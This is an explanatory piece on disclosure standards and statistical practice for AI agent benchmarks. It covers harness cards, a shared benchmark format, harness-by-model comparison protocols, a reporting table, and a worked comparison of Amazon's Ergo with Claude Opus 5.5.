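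The most detailed disclosure list for agents is the Harness Card, which has seven groups of fields. Zhang and colleagues proposed it alongside their claim that harnesses often matter more than models. The examples come from the card they filled in for the fullest harness in their experiment.

| Group | What the tester states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Machine, network access, limits on time and steps | Isolated container; 50 steps of up to 120 seconds |
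| Tools | Tool list, descriptions, error messages | Task-relevant tools only; structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, summaries, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens; summaries of old steps; retrieval of the five most relevant |
| Scheduling | Retries, stopping rule, rollback | Three attempts after a temporary failure; return to one of the last three checkpoints |
| Observability | Logs and checkpoints | Full logs; ten checkpoints kept |
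| Verification | Checks on the agent's output | Self-check at every step |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | List of allowed tools |

Without details like these, a reader could guess wrong. In the same experiment, the "full" harness solved more tasks than the "minimal" one, even though it allowed less than a sixth of the minimal harness's 200,000 tokens of context.

The card covers only the harness, so a tester could fill in every field and still leave out the model's reasoning effort, the number of runs and who paid for the test. Zhang and colleagues also want testers to report how often an agent recovers from an error within a few steps, but didn't calculate this for their own experiment.

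According to Zhang and colleagues, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard requires the same harness across submissions on nine benchmarks, instead of using a form. This rule applies only to submissions to that leaderboard. The leaderboard has published results from two harnesses on at least one of the nine benchmarks, so readers still have to check which harness produced a score.

The main US government document is NIST AI 800-2, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology to automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST released an initial draft for voluntary use on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). It doesn't appear to have published a final version. In July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation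 and Science, still linked to the draft.

The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US and the UK. Its guide is for outside evaluators and doesn't cover tests of agents, although many of its practices apply to them. One principle especially useful for interactive benchmarks is that testers should always score every model's output in the same way, but whether they should also standardize prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize's Standard and Provider Adapter conditions for ARC-AGI-3 both satisfy this principle because they use the same scoring rule.

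Canada's innovation department (ISED) belongs to the same network. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result (including statistical uncertainty) and any conflicts of interest. These disclosures are also voluntary, but they cover several things the Harness Card omits.

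Only the European rules are backed by law. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to show internal and external validity. Internal validity means the result isn't caused by a flaw in the test, and external validity means it holds outside the test. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The requirement is in the Code's chapter on safety and security, so it doesn't oblige a company to explain an ordinary coding score on a launch page.

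Nobody seems to have measured how many agent reports satisfy any of these lists. Zhang and colleagues say that testers rarely disclose the harness, but they give no count. ARC Prize promises to label the harness for each result, but its main score table omits the labels, and OpenAI's technical document on GPT-6 Astra left out the number of questions in a test it reported.

### One format for many benchmarks

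Testers who share software have less to describe and fewer chances to make mistakes. Benchmarks differ in how they present tasks, start the environment and score the work. Without a common format, a tester may have to write separate connecting code for every pair of benchmark and agent, which means *m* × *n* pieces of code for *m* benchmarks and *n* agents.

Harbor, the software that Shi and colleagues used to run 54 benchmarks, reduces this to *m* + *n*. An *adapter* translates each benchmark into Harbor's task format, which has four parts: instruction, environment, test and solution. Each agent needs only one connection to Harbor to run any task in that format. In May 2026, Harbor supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks. Connecting 22 agents to 80 benchmarks pair by pair would take 1,760 integrations, while the common format takes 102. Adding another agent takes one more integration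 instead of up to 80.

A translation can change a task's difficulty, for example by leaving out a file or shortening a time limit. To check for this, Shi and colleagues use *parity experiments*. They run the same agent, model and settings several times on both the original and adapted benchmarks, then compare the average scores and their standard errors. An automated reviewer, a junior reviewer and a senior reviewer also check each adapter.

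Suppose an agent averages 42% on the original benchmark and 44% on the adapted version, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. The difference is 2 points with a standard error of 2.1, so the experiment does not detect a change. But the results are compatible with the adapted version being 6 points easier. A parity experiment with few runs can therefore miss a change larger than many leaderboard leads.

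An average can also hide a fault that affects only a few tasks. The GAIA2 adapter passed all three stages of review even though it never triggered the events its grader was waiting for. Parity doesn't protect against faults in the original benchmark either. One SWE-bench Pro task in Harbor's collection requires specific identifiers and log messages that are not in its instructions, and a perfect translation would preserve that error.

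### One locked harness or a grid

Zhang and colleagues accept two protocols for comparing models. In a *locked-harness protocol*, every model runs in the same specified harness. In a *factorial protocol*, the tester runs several models in each of several harnesses and reports the results for every combination.

| | Locked harness | Grid of models and harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | A ranking of models in that harness | A ranking for each harness, and estimates of the model, harness and interaction effects |
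| Can't show | Whether the ranking would hold in another harness | Whether it would hold in harnesses outside the grid |
| Runs | Models × tasks × repeats | Models × harnesses × tasks × repeats |

Their own grid shows that the top-scoring model can depend on the harness, which testing in a single locked harness cannot reveal. GPT-5.4 scored highest in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one, although Kimi's lead was only half a point. Testing the three models in one harness cost between $67 and $78, compared with $216 for the grid.

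The smallest valid grid has two models and two harnesses, with the same task order, environment, grader, model settings and stopping rules throughout. The harnesses must differ in something likely to affect the result, such as how they summarize old steps. The tester also needs repeated runs or task-by-task results to distinguish an interaction between model and harness from chance.

An interaction is harder to detect than a lead because it is a difference between two differences. If the chance errors in those differences are independent, the interaction's standard error is √2 times that of a lead. On 500 tasks, a paired lead has to exceed about 4 points to be significant, so one model's gain from a harness would have to exceed the other's by about 5.7 points.

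A full grid is expensive for a large collection of benchmarks. Shi and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and harness, which took about 318,000 runs at roughly a dollar each. Running all eight of their models in all four harnesses would take twice as many runs. They found that three representative tasks per benchmark reproduced the benchmark's ranking of agents with an average correlation of 0.92. A full grid on three tasks from each of the 52 benchmarks in that analysis would take about 15,000 runs and cost perhaps $15,000. Using so few tasks is less reliable for benchmarks with varied tasks, such as the cybersecurity collection CyberGym, where the correlation was 0.75. New models might also need different representative tasks.

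A locked harness makes sense for a leaderboard that has to test each new model quickly. When the leading models have close scores, the tester should also run them on a small grid of harnesses before naming a winner. Either way, the tester should choose the harnesses before seeing the scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not stop people from picking a harness that favors one model.

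### A minimal reporting table

The lines below combine the Harness Card with ISED's list and add items that have caused disputes over published scores.

| Line | What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning effort, temperature | The released o3 scored lower on ARC-AGI-1 than the preview of the same name |
| Harness | Version, prompt, memory and retry rules | The same model can score tens of points higher in another harness |
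| Tools | Every tool, including web access | An agent with web access may find a published answer |
| Task set | Version, number of tasks, public or hidden | GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on public games and 7.8% on hidden ones |
| Budgets | Limits on actions, tokens, time, memory and attempts, and how many runs reached each | A low limit can hide an ability |
| Runs | Attempts per task and the rule for combining them | The best of ten runs is usually above the agent's average |
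| Uncertainty | Standard error or confidence interval, and which kinds of chance it covers | A small lead may be luck |
| Cost | Tokens and dollars, including failed runs | A cheaper agent may be able to try twice for the same money |
| Grader | Type, version and known error rate | Faulty tests can keep a perfect agent below 100% |
| Failures excluded | Number, reasons, and the score if they count as failures | Dropping 10 crashed runs out of 100 can turn 60% into 67% |
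| Tester and interests | Who ran the test, who paid, who could block publication | A tester with a stake may choose favorable settings |
| Transcripts | Full records, or a sample if tasks are hidden | Readers can look for copied answers and broken tools |

ISED would also ask for a sentence on the purpose of the test. This matters because heavy tuning for one model is reasonable when the goal is to find the most that model can do, but unfair when ranking models. When testers adjust prompts or scoring rules during testing, the International Network wants them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

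The uncertainty line needs the most statistical work. ISED wants confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. In AI 800-3, NIST says that statistical models called generalized linear mixed models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. NIST demonstrated this with 22 AI models on three question-answering benchmarks, so agent testers would have to extend the method to long runs.

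### Can these two scores be compared?

Given two published scores, a reader can work through these steps in order:

1. Write down the claim. "Model A is more capable than model B" requires matching harnesses, while "product A works better than product B" requires each product as its maker ships it.
2. Check that both tests used the same tasks and the same version of the grader. If they didn't, stop here unless someone has run one system on both versions.
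3. Check that the scores are the same kind of number. A pass@1 can't be set against a best-of-five result, or partial credit against all-or-nothing scoring.
4. Compare the model settings, harnesses and tools. Treat a missing setting as a possible difference, since two blanks aren't a match.
5. Compare the budgets and see how many runs reached them.
6. Work out whether the gap is larger than chance would explain, using paired results if they are available.
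7. Find out who ran each test, and whether the tester's interests would push the gap up or down.
8. Narrow the claim until the remaining differences can't overturn it. If nothing useful is left, don't compare the scores.

Confidence intervals can mislead at the sixth step. Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, though ISED's post suggests that such models may be no different. For example, two scores near 70% on 500 tasks each have an interval of about 4 points either way, so the intervals overlap when one model leads by 6 points. That lead is statistically significant even if the models attempted separate sets of tasks, and more clearly so if they attempted the same ones.

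Passing every step makes the scores comparable, but it doesn't make them valid measures of ability. According to Jarmak, validity also requires that the benchmark resemble the work of interest, that the agent not have seen the solutions, and that the grader reject wrong answers.

### Amazon's Ergo and Claude Opus 5.5

On December 1, 2026, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, a model with downloadable weights, and published its scores beside those of twelve other models. On AI SWE, a coding test that Amazon built from tasks across its own businesses, Ergo scored 65.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%.

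The claim that Opus 5.5 is better at this kind of coding has some support. Both scores are pass@1 on the same benchmark, and Amazon ran both models. The 19.9-point gap is also too large to be luck unless the test has very few tasks. With a single run and without pairing results by task, about 35 tasks would be enough to make the gap statistically significant.

The harness is the weak point in this comparison. Amazon's results table names the models but doesn't give the harness or reasoning effort for each score, so readers have to look for them in the model card, which describes the model in more detail. On another coding test, changing the harness lowered one model's score by nearly 48 points. The 20-point gap here is between two agents, and it can't be credited entirely to their models until the settings are known.

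Amazon had every reason to find settings that suited Ergo, but its competitor Opus still came out far ahead. The ranking is therefore probably right, though the size of the gap is much less certain. If the harness favored Ergo, Opus's lead would be larger under neutral conditions.

Ergo's 6.8-point lead on AI SWE over Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of the other open models, calls for more caution. Establishing a lead of that size would take about 390 tasks with single runs, or roughly 200 with a paired comparison. Here, any favorable treatment of Ergo would inflate the lead. Amazon kept the tasks' data out of training, which is a strength, but a team that repeatedly checks its models on its own test can still end up choosing the version that does best on it.

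The claim should also cover only AI SWE, not coding in general. On the public benchmark DeepSWE, again in Amazon's own runs, Ergo scored 74.2% and Opus 5.5 scored 71.3%. Ergo may have trained on more material resembling the public tasks, or Amazon's internal work may require different skills. We can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone.

Elsewhere in the table, Amazon combines its own runs with results from independent leaderboards and labels the source of each. On the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, Amazon ranks Ergo first among open models with 31.5, ahead of GLM 5.3 with 30.2. Ergo's score comes from Amazon's own run and GLM's from an outside leaderboard, so the 1.3-point lead is weak evidence for the ranking.

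Cost also matters to a buyer. Ergo averaged $1.41 and 14.3 minutes per AI SWE task, compared with $1.58 and 21.7 minutes for Kimi. Dividing cost by success rate gives $2.16 per solved task for Ergo and $2.70 for Kimi, so Ergo is about 20% cheaper, twice the 10% that Amazon advertises. Opus 5.5 would be cheaper than Ergo per solved task only if it cost less than $1.84 per attempt, though a company that loses a lot of money on every failed task might reasonably pay more.

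### Cost, secrecy and hidden tasks

Only some lines in the reporting table are expensive to fill in, although some testers object that disclosure costs too much. The model version, limits, tools and prompt are already in the configuration files, and the number of failed runs is in the logs. Repeated runs and grids do cost money, and the International Network treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. Testers who can afford only one run can still disclose that they ran the test once.

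The objection about trade secrets is stronger. Companies compete partly on their harnesses, and a full description could help a rival copy one. But most of the comparison steps need only the version, the tools, the limits, and whether the harness retries, checks or summarizes. A company can publish these without its source code and give the rest to an outside tester under a confidentiality agreement. ISED supports this kind of tiered disclosure for sensitive details, though it prevents other researchers from reproducing the result. A company that won't disclose even the basic features can still advertise how well its product does, but it shouldn't present the score as evidence about the model.

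A report must not reveal hidden tasks. ISED recommends withholding a large share of any test set to limit practice on similar tasks. It suggests that evaluators explain how they built and validated the tasks, perhaps with synthetic examples, instead of publishing sensitive data. Nearly every line in the reporting table is safe to publish for a hidden benchmark, since a token limit or a count of crashed runs reveals nothing about the tasks.

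A full transcript of a run reveals the task, so a tester can publish transcripts from the public tasks and let an independent auditor read those from the hidden tasks. Benchmarks that replace their tasks regularly, as ARC Prize plans to do about once a year, could also release the old hidden tasks and their transcripts once the new version is in use. Outsiders could then check the graders and look for copied answers, although the scores would no longer be current.
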